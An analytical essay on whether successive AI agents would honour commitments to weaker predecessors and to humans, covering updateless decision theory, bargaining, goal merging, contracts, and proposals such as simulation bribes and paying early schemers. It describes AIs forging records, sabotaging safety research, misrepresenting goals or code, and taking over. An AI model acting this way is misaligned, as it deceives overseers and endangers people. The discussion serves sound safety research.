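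An AI agent may find it easy to hide what it did, because its successor often arrives after the event and has to rely on records that the agent may have kept itself. The agent could cut its predecessor's share from 10% to 5% and alter the records to show 10%. An agent could also invent an excuse. For example, New could take Middle's servers and falsely claim to be punishing Middle for robbing Old. If Old no longer runs, there may be nobody left to contradict New.

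Digital records could also make conduct easier to check than it is among humans. Several parties could hold copies, so that comparing them would expose a change to any one. An old model's files might show what it received and when. A much more capable successor should be good at spotting forgeries, and an agent that doesn't know how good its successor will be has reason to be careful. But the successor can't inspect records the agent has destroyed, and may have to decide whether missing records are a sign of guilt.

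The successor also needs its own successor to know what it knew. If it rightly refuses to pay a cheat but can't pass on the evidence, the next generation may mistake it for a cheat and refuse to pay it. It may therefore decide that forgiving the cheat is safer. An agent that expects to be forgiven has little reason to pay, even if its own successor saw everything.

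## Whether decision theory gives a reason to spare the weaker

A successor has no punishment to fear if it can hide what it does or if nobody will ever be strong enough to judge it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, concludes that a superintelligence in this position would have no practical reason to keep its word. Some decision theorists think it might have one. In their view, an agent's choice is linked to the choices of other agents that reason as it does, which can give it a selfish reason to spare a weaker agent even when nobody is watching.

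### Paying after the coin has landed

The blogger Scott Alexander explains the idea in *The Hour I First Believed* with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. God, whose predictions are always right, tells you that he has tossed a coin. If it had come up tails, he would have given you $1,000,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay him $5 after heads. The coin came up heads, and he asks you for the $5.

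Most people refuse, because the million depended on a result that didn't happen. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $499,997.50 on average (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $5), and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned how the coin fell, so it pays. Paying is the better policy even if the predictions are right only slightly more than half the time (above 50.00025%), because the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss.

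In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, suggests a way to understand how a choice made today could affect a prediction made yesterday. He distinguishes a person from their decision algorithm, the procedure that turns a description of a problem into a choice. The person makes the choice only today, but a simple enough procedure could also have run yesterday inside the predictor's model of the person. It would have given the same answer, as two calculators do when they work out the same sum.

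Under two rival theories, you should not pay. Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by its effects, and the only effect of paying is losing $5. Evidential decision theory also takes into account what an act is evidence of, but you already know that the coin came up heads, so paying is no evidence of a million dollars. Evidential decision theory can give the same answer as UDT when the relevant fact is still unknown.

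### From the coin to a line of agents

Suppose Middle can take everything Old has, and New will later be able to do the same to Middle. If Middle and New reason similarly, they will probably make similar choices, so Middle can treat its own decision to spare Old as evidence that New will spare Middle. On UDT, the link between the two decisions is logical, because both come from the same procedure.

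New doesn't need to know what Middle did. Forging the records could defeat a contract that later generations enforce by punishment, but it would gain Middle nothing here. If Middle's reasoning leads it to cheat and hide the evidence, it should expect the same reasoning to lead New to cheat.

The earlier model of payments between generations shows how similar Middle and New must be for Middle to pay. A generation paid if δ(q − r)g ≥ 1, where q was the chance that its successor would pay it if it had paid, and r the chance if it had refused. In that model, q and r differed because of what the successor could see, but they can also differ because the two agents are similar. If New matches Middle's choice with probability m, whether Middle pays or refuses, then q − r is 2m − 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a growth factor of 3, Middle pays if m is at least about 69%. With a growth factor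 of 1.2, m must be at least 96%.

UDT might also help with the last agent in a line, whose refusal makes the contract unravel. An evidential reasoner that knows it is last refuses, because it has no successor whose choice its own could be evidence about. An updateless agent honors the contract if it would have chosen the policy of doing so before learning its place in the line.

Whether it would have chosen that policy depends on how its utility grows with its resources. Suppose two agents have an equal chance of getting 100 servers, and the other will get none. They consider a rule that the one with the servers gives 10 to the other. If utility is the square root of the number of servers, the rule raises each agent's expected utility from 5 to about 6.3. If utility is proportional to the number of servers, the rule makes no difference to expected utility, because each agent expects 50 servers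 with or without it. The agents would then need some other reason to adopt it, such as avoiding losses from a fight.

Alexander imagines a poor person asking a rich one for money on the grounds that, had their places been reversed, the poor person would have given if the rich one would have. He admits that this skips over whether the poor person can predict the rich one's thoughts, and whether either really decided before knowing who was rich. The second problem is especially serious for a successor, which may know that it is the stronger agent from the day it starts running. It would have to reason from a state of ignorance it was never in, and there is no agreed rule for how much knowledge it should set aside. At the extreme, it would reason as if it didn't know which agent it was, and so give weight to everybody's goals. One commenter finds some hope in this but adds that it "could be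 crazy".

Philosophers also dispute whether the reasoning is sound. Yudkowsky and Soares developed functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal explains why he thinks the theory is wrong. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* objects that the theory depends on what would follow if a mathematical fact, such as the output of a procedure, were different, a question it says is unlikely to have a definite answer. Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, no longer fully endorses it, though he still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows.

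Competition may not favour agents that reason this way, either. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a decision theory can be best by its own calculation of expected utility without its users acquiring more resources. A successor that won such a competition might therefore use causal decision theory and see no link between its choice and anyone else's.

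### Alexander's story of the two brothers

Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* shows how agents that do see the link might make peace. More than two billion years ago, an AI called 9-tsiak wakes and calculates that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence in the universe, and that any older one will have a decisive lead in resources. (The older agent is stronger in the story, whereas the newer one is stronger in a line of improving AI models.) Expecting to lose everything, 9-tsiak models the rival it fears most so that it can negotiate its surrender in advance.

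The model, which calls itself Older Brother, says that it is scared too. When it first woke, it also thought it was probably not the oldest and began by planning its surrender. It proposes a pact in which the stronger AI protects the weaker one's values as long as this isn't too inconvenient. The two could merge their goals into a weighted average, or the weaker could keep its own star system. 9-tsiak accepts the pact.

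Older Brother then asks 9-tsiak to spare the biological civilisation that will one day create it. 9-tsiak refuses at first, because beings that don't exist have no leverage. Older Brother answers that, if it comes to exist, it will destroy any AI that had not committed to sparing its creators. 9-tsiak gives in, and also promises to hide its large engineering works from young species. The story ends on Earth in 2114, where a man asks a sixty-year-old AI why no aliens ever colonised the planet. The AI says that it was responsible, because older AIs had left the Earth alone for billions of years knowing that an AI like it might one day be built there.

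The pact would therefore protect the first generation as well as AIs, but it assumes a great deal.

The decision-theoretic case for sparing weaker AIs requires each AI to be unsure of its rank when it commits to doing so. A new model usually knows that it is stronger than its predecessor. But it can't be sure that nothing stronger will follow, so it has a better reason to want mercy from a successor than to think it might have been weaker than its predecessor.

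The AIs must also want to avoid the gamble of war. One reader of the story observed that an AI that values resources linearly would prefer a 50.001% chance of getting the whole universe to a guaranteed half. Risk alone wouldn't deter such an AI from war, though the damage from fighting might.

The AIs must be able to predict one another and must all converge on the same pact. Another reader proposed the opposite commitment, to kill every younger rival and every civilisation that might produce one. An AI that expected all the others to do this would gain little by being merciful. Mercy looks like the only reasonable policy in the story partly because the story leaves out this alternative.

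A sceptical reader disputed the claim that an AI can bargain before it exists, replying that any AI thinking about the matter already exists and that nothing it does can undo this. Such an AI could make peace with every AI it meets and still conquer civilisations that haven't built one. Carrying out Older Brother's threat would also be dangerous, because an AI that had long been conquering civilisations might be strong enough to win the war.

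### Logical and literal ancestors

Ngo compared his appeal to history with UDT, which he reads as having diverging copies of an agent defer to their last common ancestor. A commenter objected that UDT instead has an agent defer to its logical ancestor, which is the same reasoning with less information and need not be an agent that actually existed earlier.

The commenter's example is the normal distribution, or bell curve. A person who understands it can ask what they would have believed before seeing some data. They can coordinate with versions of themselves that saw different data, but not with a version that has never heard of the normal distribution, because that version couldn't predict what they would do. Similarly, removing New's latest information wouldn't turn New into Old, which may lack the concepts New reasons with. In that case, UDT gives New no special reason to defer to Old,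 even if Old built it.

Ngo replied that it seemed odd to put this in absolute terms. The more two versions of an agent differ, the less correlated their choices are, but some correlation remains. He added that UDT should also apply to how we deal with other people, who differ from us in many ways.

The commenter answered that an agent must either cooperate or defect, even though correlation may come in degrees. Suppose two players each get 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. Let m be the chance that the other player's choice matches one's own. Cooperating is worth 5m + 1(1 − m), or 1 + 4m. Defecting is worth 2m + 10(1 − m), or 10 − 8m. Cooperation is better only if m is above 75%. At 60%, cooperating is worth 3.4 and defecting 5.2.

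The threshold varies with the payoffs, which leaves some room for Ngo's view. It was barely above 50% in the coin example, and about 69% for a generation that expects a successor three times its size. If the successor were ten times its size, the threshold would be about 56%. But a successor ten times as powerful is likely to think less like its predecessor than a slightly better one would, so m may fall along with the threshold. Nobody has measured this for AI models.

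Even a high correlation between Middle and New may not help Old. Middle could spare only the weaker agents that reason as it does, rather than all of them. It would then rob Old and expect New to spare Middle under the same rule. Middle gives up less this way than by sparing all weaker agents, and it is just as well protected if New regards it as a fellow reasoner. Middle has a reason to spare all weaker agents if it fears that it will look as primitive to New as Old looks to Middle. But if the gap is that wide, Middle has less reason to think that its choice is linked to New's.

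### Humans as the weaker party

In 2022 Soares argued that decision theory would not protect people from a superintelligence with different goals. He wrote that agents using theories like updateless decision theory cooperate only when this gets them more of what they want. He imagined such an agent facing a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it. The rock cooperates whatever the agent does, so the agent defects if this is the only game in its world.

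People who release an AI that they don't understand are like the rock. If they see a 50% chance that the AI will give them half the universe, and think this is better than they would get from the next AI, they will release it. They would also release a treacherous AI, because it would look the same to them. Their decision doesn't depend on what the AI will do later, so the AI gets more by keeping everything.

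To strike a real bargain, people would have to release the AI only if it would honour the deal. They would have to understand its mind well enough to be sure that no hidden part of it would later cancel the promise. They would also have to state what they wanted in terms that the AI reasons with. Soares thinks that anyone who could do all this could probably build an AI that shared human goals, and wouldn't need the bargain. A commenter on Ngo's proposal similarly concluded that neither the generational contract nor UDT can replace alignment.

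An AI predecessor that understood its successor's code would be better able to bargain. But the argument still applies, because an agent that can verify a complicated bargain can perhaps build a successor with the right goals instead.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepted much of this but thought it missed the main question. Even if people can't bargain for half the universe, an AI might use a millionth or a trillionth of its resources to fulfil the wishes of people now alive. Soares thinks even one star, about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, is too much to expect from decision theory. A superintelligence that studied its makers closely enough could become certain, to about one part in 10²⁴, that their choice had never depended on its own.

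Greenblatt argues that even without a bargain with the makers, the AI might spare people because it cares about them slightly, or because somebody else offers it something in return. Greenblatt's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, which would lose it well under a billionth of its long-run resources. He puts the chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least some small motive of this kind at about 85%.

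A reader who replied to the notes put the chance at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader argues that getting an AI to care about people in the way they would want requires alignment to succeed so well that the AI probably wouldn't take over. If the training only partly worked, the AI would be more likely to value something distorted, such as crude simulated humans that constantly praise it. The reader therefore gives only about 1% to the AI's own concern for people, another 1% to deals with humans in other branches of history where alignment succeeded, and 5% to 10% to deals with aliens. Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings elsewhere care about human survival, so the two disagree about outside deals as well as the AI's own motives, and both of their estimates are guesses.

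### A reward for AIs that spare their makers

Perhaps the reward could come from people in histories that go better. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humans succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their goals, they should later run many simulations of societies on the verge of building AI. The simulations would be good enough to fool a young AI that had just taken over its world. The simulators would give the AI ten real planets if it let the simulated people live freely, and at most a server to run on if it didn't.

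An AI that has just taken over the real world can't tell that it isn't in such a simulation. Suppose it values each additional planet equally and assigns probability p to being in one. If it spares people by leaving the Earth alone, it gains ten planets if it is being simulated and loses one if it isn't. It should therefore spare them if 10p is more than 1 − p, or p is above about 9%.

Before it is clever enough to test whether its world is real, the AI must modify itself so that it will never harm people. It keeps this restraint even if it later learns that nobody was simulating it, much as the updateless agent pays after heads. But it doesn't have to use UDT, because an ordinary calculation under uncertainty leads to the same choice.

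The AI could lose much more than one planet by sparing people, because doing so might slow its expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the resources within reach, and suggests that the simulators should offer more to an AI that cares about this loss.

In the discussion that followed, Soares objected that the number of simulations would make no difference to an AI that cares about the whole world rather than its own experience. Such an AI would consider how much the survivors could offer it. If humans fail at alignment in most histories for the same reasons, the few survivors would have to spread their offer over a great many failures. He also doubted that people who fail could take much credit for a rescue, and compared them to a child who sees a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big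 and strong.

Dai questioned whether anyone alive today can bind people in the distant future, who will have survived and may prefer to keep their planets. He pointed out that an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi replied that the adult would probably honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of it on action figures, which is closer to what the proposal would require.

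Another commenter suggested that an AI that had won could run simulations of its own to convince its younger self that it was safe to pursue its goals. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources compared with providing the rewards. Some humans would give up many planets to save one Earth, but an AI with linear returns would not give up many planets to gain one.

Soares and Matolcsi then argued in private and tried to agree on the terms of a bet. Soares conceded that he had been wrong to think the simulators couldn't pick out the right AIs to reward. He still saw the scheme as a complicated version of selling people, or stored copies of their minds, to passing aliens who want them. On that view, the future depends heavily on the buyers' tastes, and he expects it to be strange rather than pleasant.

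An AI could face the same uncertainty when it deals with an older AI. Present models often recognise tests, so their successors may well wonder whether a chance to rob a predecessor is a test. That doubt could restrain them regardless of what their own successors would do. The restraint would end once they were sure the situation was real, unless they had already committed themselves to it.

### Survival without peace

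An AI that has a reason to keep some people alive may still have no reason to avoid a war with them. Matolcsi would reduce the ten-planet reward in proportion to the number of people an AI killed while taking over. He admits this would hardly matter to an AI that could improve its chance of winning a universe by using weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt likewise thinks a very small motive could stop an AI from killing people as a side effect of industrial growth, but would do little to reduce deaths in the takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about half of all living people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%.

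Levin replied in 2026, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, that the outcome would probably be more extreme, with either relatively few deaths or extinction. One of his reasons is that people are unlikely to die passively as industry expands around them, and would fight back. If he is right, how the fighting goes matters more than whether the AI would leave a peaceful population alone.

The promise of a small share may also fail to stop a predecessor from attacking first. In the earlier model, a preventive attack was worth 48% of a data centre's output to a predecessor with a 60% chance of winning. A predecessor with linear returns would not give that up for a guaranteed share of one billionth, though one with steeply diminishing returns might. Many people would surely prefer a safe Earth to a 60% chance of ruling everything and a 40% chance of death.

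But they would have to believe that the Earth was safe. If the successor would spare people only because of how it reasons about other agents or possible simulators, people can't check that it reasons this way, and a treacherous successor would claim that it did. Even if Greenblatt and Matolcsi's arguments are right about what a victorious AI would do, people could still reasonably decide to fight it while they had a chance.

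## How to divide resources between older and newer agents

A successor that is willing to share with its predecessor still has to decide how much to give. The two could divide their servers by a fixed rule, bargain over them, merge into one agent that serves both goals, or sign a contract that a third party enforces. Whichever they choose, they again face the commitment problem, because they need a way to stop the stronger agent from later taking back what it gave.

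### Fixed shares

These calculations are the author's own. Suppose each new generation takes control of all the servers, keeps 90% and passes 10% to its predecessor. The predecessor keeps 90% of what it receives and passes on the rest, and so on. With five generations, the newest has 90% of the total, and the three before it have 9%, 0.9% and 0.09%. The first has no predecessor, so it keeps all of the 0.01% that reaches it. The newest never gives up more than 10%, however many generations there are.

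A 0.01% share may be more or less than the first generation started with. Each new generation multiplies total resources by g and cuts the first generation's share to a tenth of its previous size, so the first generation's holding grows if g is above 10 and shrinks if g is below 10.

Under another rule, predecessors keep the servers they already have and the successor gets only the new ones. If the number of servers has grown by a factor of g, the successor forgoes 1/g of the new total. The table compares the two rules for five generations, the first of which starts with 100 servers.

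| Growth factor | First generation's servers if each passes on 10% | First generation's servers if all keep what they have | Newest forgoes if it passes on 10% | Newest forgoes if all keep what they have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 100 | 10% | 33% |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 1,600 | 100 | 10% | 5% |

If every agent kept what it had, an agent that needs 50 servers for its archive would be safe at any growth factor. A paperclip maker with linear returns would prefer the 10% rule if it expected very fast growth. Successors have the opposite preferences. They have the most reason to oppose letting every agent keep what it has when growth stops, because a newcomer would then get nothing.

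Passing resources back from newer agents to older ones also depends on every generation in between handing them on. If each of the four handovers has a 90% chance of happening, the first generation has only a 66% chance of receiving anything. If every agent instead keeps what it has, no handovers are needed, and a predecessor can tell at once if a server is gone. A predecessor that only counts its servers could still miss a loss of what Ngo calls empowerment, for instance if its successor cuts off the electricity.

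### What bargaining would give each side

Agents that can't agree on a rule may bargain according to their strength. The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard solution in 1950. It starts from each party's disagreement point, which is what that party gets if bargaining fails. A party's gain is how much more than this the deal gives it, and the Nash solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two gains.

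Suppose a predecessor and a successor dispute one unit of resources. A fight would destroy a fifth of it, and the predecessor would have a 6.25% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.05 to the predecessor and 0.75 to the successor, and avoiding the fight saves the other 0.2. If both have linear returns, the Nash solution splits this saving equally, so the predecessor gets 0.15 and the successor gets 0.85. Each gains 0.1 compared with fighting, and the product of their gains is 0.01. If the predecessor got only 0.1, the gains would be 0.05 and 0.15, and the product would fall to 0.0075.

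With linear returns, the predecessor's share is

(1 + its own disagreement point − the successor's disagreement point)/2.

If each agent had an even chance of winning, both disagreement points would be 0.4 and each would get half. As the predecessor weakens, its disagreement point falls and the successor's rises, and both changes reduce the predecessor's share. Even with no chance of winning, the predecessor would get 0.1, half of what the fight would destroy. If the successor could also win without destroying anything, the predecessor would get nothing, as in the jungle.

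Most of a weak predecessor's share therefore comes from the damage it could do. If a fight would destroy 40% of the resources instead of 20%, its share would rise from 0.15 to about 0.24, even with the same chance of winning. This gives it a reason to prepare sabotage even if it does not want to fight.

An agent with diminishing returns to resources gets a smaller share. If the predecessor's utility is the square root of its resources, it values a small chance of a large prize less, so its share falls from 0.15 to about 0.095. Such an agent is easier to make peace with, partly because it will accept less.

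The Nash solution describes a bargain at one moment, so the predecessor would like to bargain early, while it is still strong, and make the result permanent. Even the eventual winner might agree to this if it didn't yet know it would win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty, so waiting until everybody knows more can make them impossible. But once the uncertainty is gone, the winner will want to be released from the deal.

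A bargainer may also overstate what it would get without a deal (its disagreement point), as Critch (2017) warns in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. If the predecessor convinced the successor that the predecessor's disagreement point was 0.15 instead of 0.05, the predecessor's share would rise to 0.2. If both exaggerated enough, they would seem to have nothing to bargain over.

Sometimes an agent's claim to greater strength is true, but proving it would waste an advantage, such as a security hole that the other side could then close. The other side could promise in advance to concede more if an agreed check confirms the secret. Even so, mentioning that a secret exists reveals some information.

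### Agents that can bind themselves

AI agents may be able to commit to a bargaining position in ways that people can't. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, each agent chooses a program that sets its demands based on information about the other agent's program. One program demands everything if it can prove that the other agent would give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. If the agents lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70%, each follows its plan for what to do without a deal, which may be to fight.

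The model doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium or predict each other correctly. Before they settle on a program, they can commit to part of one, wait until they have better ways to commit, or refuse to receive information. An agent might refuse information so that its opponent gains nothing by committing first. For example, a predecessor could announce, before its successor exists, that it will never accept less than half. But a successor that had avoided learning of this might demand 85%, leaving both committed to incompatible demands.

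A commenter suggests a way to make such collisions less disastrous. Suppose each side demands 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Each side then ends up with 47%, and they lose 6% between them instead of everything. Without the extra punishment, an agent could demand 70% at no risk to itself, hoping its opponent would ask for only 30%. However, the scheme requires each side to be able to destroy the other's property, and a weak predecessor may lack that ability.

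### Merging two goals into one agent

Two agents could avoid dividing anything by replacing themselves with a single agent that serves both. Economists also call an efficient outcome Pareto optimal: nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The economist John Harsanyi showed that, when two parties have the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal agent acting for both maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities:

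w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The earlier merger of a paperclip maker and a staple maker is an example.

An agent's share of the resources after a merger can differ from its weight in the merged utility function. Suppose the archive agent merges with its successor at weights of 0.15 and 0.85. If both have linear returns, a server adds 0.15 to the weighted sum when it preserves books and 0.85 when it does what the successor wanted, so the merged agent uses no servers to preserve books. If both have square-root utility, the archive gets about 3% of the servers. It would need a weight of about 0.3 to get 15%.

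Ngo objects to weighted sums because they can lead to all-or-nothing outcomes. In his example, Alice and Bob each value cake linearly, so the merged agent gives all the cake to whichever of them has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, and a tiny incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin to decide whose goal it will serve, but the loser would then have a strong reason to break the deal. They also can't add a concern for fairness, because the sum includes only their separate goals.

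Ryan Greenblatt replied that an agent with truly linear returns wouldn't mind getting nothing half the time if it got slightly more than twice as much the rest of the time. Suppose 100 servers can produce either 120 units for one party or 100 for the other, and each party is equally likely to be the one that could get 120. Splitting the servers evenly would give each party 55 units on average. A merged agent that served only the party easier to satisfy would give each an average of 60. Greenblatt added that the merged agent would give some cake to both Alice and Bob if they had diminishing returns, or if cake became harder to provide as one person got more of it. They could negotiate the weights to reflect what each brought to the merger.

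Another participant argued that two AIs would surely want a Pareto-optimal merger, since otherwise a different merger would be better for both. This again implies a weighted sum, with a coin toss in cases like Ngo's.

Ngo accepted Greenblatt's points but thought that the approach fails once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. He compared the problem to a marriage, where decisions would be most consistent if one partner made all of them and took the other's wishes into account. But few people would trust a partner that much, because somebody with complete power has little reason to keep considering the other. Both partners therefore keep some power and accept some inconsistency, as democracies do. For a predecessor, the danger is that the "merged" agent will just be the successor, which has promised to consider the predecessor's wishes but may not keep doing so.

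He suggests that agents bargain over procedures that give each of them a reason to take part honestly. For example, when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, neither has to know the other's tastes or trust what the other says about them. Two agents could also each take charge of one kind of decision, or pick at random who makes each decision. A predecessor with a 15% chance of making each decision would always have a chance at the next one, whereas a single coin toss for all of them could leave it with no decisions to make from the first day. However, even cutting and choosing works only if the chooser can't take both pieces.

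### Weights that favour the better predictor

Harsanyi's result changes when the parties have different beliefs. Critch studied two parties, such as two nations or a couple buying a household robot, who choose a policy for a machine that will act for both. He proved that for the policy to be Pareto-optimal, the machine must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also shift weight over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what it observes.

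In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 27. They are in effect betting on the colour, although neither cares about it. A robot that gives their utilities fixed weights can't follow this second policy, because the colour doesn't change what the cake is worth to either of them.

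This works against an older agent if its successor predicts better. Suppose they merge with equal weights. The predecessor gives each event in a series a 50% chance, the successor gives each 80%, and 80% of them happen. After ten events, the predecessor's weight has fallen from 50% to about 13%. After a hundred, it is about four billionths. The predecessor could have rationally agreed to this because it expected its own predictions to be more accurate.

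The older agent could protect itself by adopting its successor's beliefs before the merger. If they agree about everything, neither can gain weight at the other's expense. Critch's result assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. But an older agent that can't check its successor's predictions might adopt false ones. Critch also suggests that a party might give up some weight in return for useful information, and an older agent may have to do this to learn from its successor.

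Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a clearer version of the result and note that the parties must still uphold the contract after the bets are settled. A much stronger successor that loses its bets may be able to leave the merger and take the servers with it, while a predecessor that loses can do little. Critch's theorem doesn't account for what each party could get by leaving. A policy that serves only one party is also Pareto optimal, so the theorem can't by itself identify a deal that both would accept.

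### Changing one's goals to get a better deal

A merger also gives agents a reason to misstate their goals beforehand, or even to change them. Ngo imagines an agent that demands extra cake, falsely claiming that it gets very angry without it. If the other agent wants proof, the first could modify itself so that it really does get angry, and an inspection would then confirm the claim.

The obvious defence is to base the merger on the goals each agent had before bargaining began, perhaps by studying how it was trained. A commenter thought a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess at another's real goals. Ngo doubted this for agents of similar intelligence, because greater intelligence helps an agent deceive as well as detect deception. A far more capable successor may easily detect its predecessor's deception, but the predecessor has no such advantage.

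Self-modification can also make a promise believable. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI may change its goals if three conditions hold:

- The AI expects the change to serve its old goals better than leaving them alone would.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its goals.

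In the paper's opening story, an AI that cares only about paperclips fears that its programmers will switch it off. It can't credibly promise to look after them later, so it changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. It still has these new goals when it becomes powerful enough to turn everybody into paperclips, so it no longer wants to do that.

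A successor that did this while it was still weak would have no desire to break the deal once it was strong. But the second condition fails if the successor is already much stronger than everybody else when it starts. Miller and colleagues say such an AI would probably leave its goals alone. The AI in their story also worries that its past self may have hidden a mechanism that will restore its old goals, and a predecessor would have even more reason to worry about this. At the other extreme, they think intense competition among equals could lead AIs to replace almost all of their original goals with ones that make others treat them well.

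The ability to change goals may also weaken ordinary reputation as a reason to keep promises. An agent that has broken a promise could rewrite itself to be trustworthy and start again, so it has less to lose by breaking one.

### Checking what the other agent really is

In a proposal called secure joint construction, two agents build a merged agent that runs code they have agreed on, and both watch its manufacture. They then transfer all their resources to it and shut down. If everything goes as planned, no stronger party is left to break the deal.

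Ngo replied that this works only if the new agent's goals are explicit in its code. Two AIs that consist of billions of learned numbers can't add up their utility functions if neither can find its own. They could train a new model together and bargain over the document that describes how it should behave. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists such a document as a possible subject of dispute. But training may not produce the goals in the document. The predecessor must also make sure that the successor hasn't secretly kept a copy of itself or some servers. And the new agent will one day build a successor of its own, which may not keep the weights agreed for the two utility functions.

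An agent that doesn't want to merge could show its code to prove that it will keep a promise. A commenter in *Proof of Collusion* describes how this can fail. An AI writes a program that cooperates if and only if its partner does, and presents it as its own source code. The partner reads the program and cooperates, but the AI is running different code and betrays the partner. To rule this out, the AI would have to prove that its hardware runs the program it showed. The commenter suggests that this would take tamper-resistant chips, checks on what a computer loads when it starts, and audits of chip factories.

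A weak predecessor would struggle to do such an audit, especially if its successor designed the chips. It would be better off if the checks were in place before the successor became powerful. The British research funding agency ARIA plans to support work of this kind. Its *Scaling Trust programme thesis* proposes to fund open-source tools and basic research on secure coordination between agents, and to set up public challenges to test the results.

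### Contracts for retirement and bequest

Hanson's remedy relies on law instead of engineering. Older generations would save while they are productive and pay younger generations to promise to support them and preserve some of their loyalties. He thinks this is much easier than Chalmers' ideal of proving that every future AI will have benign values.

His answer to the problem of reneging is that successors will need contracts with one another. If consistent enforcement becomes deeply established, they will hesitate to break their contracts with older agents, because others might then stop trusting contracts in general. Suppose the newer agents' dealings with one another are worth 100 units to them, and they owe the older agents 5 units. They should hand over the 5 units if refusing would create more than a 5% chance that the whole system collapses.

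Existing law suggests that newer agents could refuse to honor older agents' compounding claims without causing a collapse. In Overcoming Bias' *Ancestor Worship is Efficient*, Hanson notes that, according to historical records, interest rates consistently exceeded 9% a year from 3000 BC to AD 1350. A claim compounding at that rate would have grown by a factor of more than 10^162 over the period. By the usual methods of economics, society should then be willing to spend up to that many dollars to do something for which an ancestor in 3000 BC would have paid one dollar. Hanson agrees that this would bankrupt everybody. He blames the high interest rates on the law, under which many long-term deals with the dead are unenforceable. If trusts had been free to accumulate wealth, he argues, they would have come to dominate the world economy and interest rates would have fallen to a sensible level.

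Ordinary contracts have survived this refusal, and newer agents could similarly keep their promises to one another while making an exception for older ones. Older agents would be harder to single out if they used the same contracts as everyone else, because cancelling their claims would then mean cancelling many others.

The example also shows why a contract should promise a share of resources instead of a fixed rate of interest. If a predecessor's claim starts at 1% of the economy and grows by 9% a year while the economy grows by 3%, it will equal the whole economy in about 81 years. The successor will have to default before then. A claim to a fixed 1% share never reaches that point. *Coalitional agency* similarly says that, in general, later agents will be under great pressure to break promises when the earlier agents were badly mistaken and keeping the promises has become very burdensome.

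Even an institution that survives may stop doing what its founder paid for. A reader of Hanson's post quotes an account of New College, Oxford, which the bishop William of Wykeham founded in 1379 largely so that its members would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and ordered the college to keep them in preference to everyone else if money ran short. By the time of the account, the choir was thriving, but the college had one chaplain and no clerks, and said only two prayers a year for him. Similarly, if an AI left money to preserve its archive, its successors might keep the archive running but discard the records it was meant to preserve.

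### Paying early AIs to cooperate

Humans could offer a contract to an AI that is about to become obsolete. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers an AI that secretly has its own goals but has less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either directly or through a successor. In the paper's fictional example, a model in March 2028 is too weak to take over, so it mostly does its job and quietly sabotages safety research. The company never finds out, and in December it releases a stronger model that takes over.

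In the proposed deal, humans pay the first AI to admit that its goals differ from theirs, stop its sabotage, report security holes and help make later models safe. The payment goes to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, since an AI can't sign a legally binding contract. The AI can spend the money on anything harmless, such as a cause it favours or computing time to think about its own values. A third party holds most of the money in escrow until better tools can show whether the AI kept its word.

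This resembles the coalitions discussed earlier, with humans as Old, the early AI as Middle and the later AI as New. Middle could side with New instead, but New doesn't exist yet, so it can't make an agreement. New may also have unrelated goals and no reason to reward Middle for its help. Redwood Research compares the early AI to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying it in the hope that the attackers will offer a reward, and notes that such people have had mixed success.

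A deal between humans and an AI may produce large gains. Suppose humans have a 60% chance of keeping control of the future without the AI's help and an 80% chance with it, and the AI has a 1% chance of getting everything if there is no deal. If both sides have linear returns to resources, the AI should accept any share above 1.25% of a future that humans control, and humans should be willing to offer up to 25%. If the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that humans will keep their promise, it needs at least 2.5%. If it thinks the chance is below 5%, no share is acceptable to both sides. An AI with diminishing returns would often accept far less, and one comment on *Making deals with early schemers* says that a very small fraction of all future resources would be enough for such AIs.

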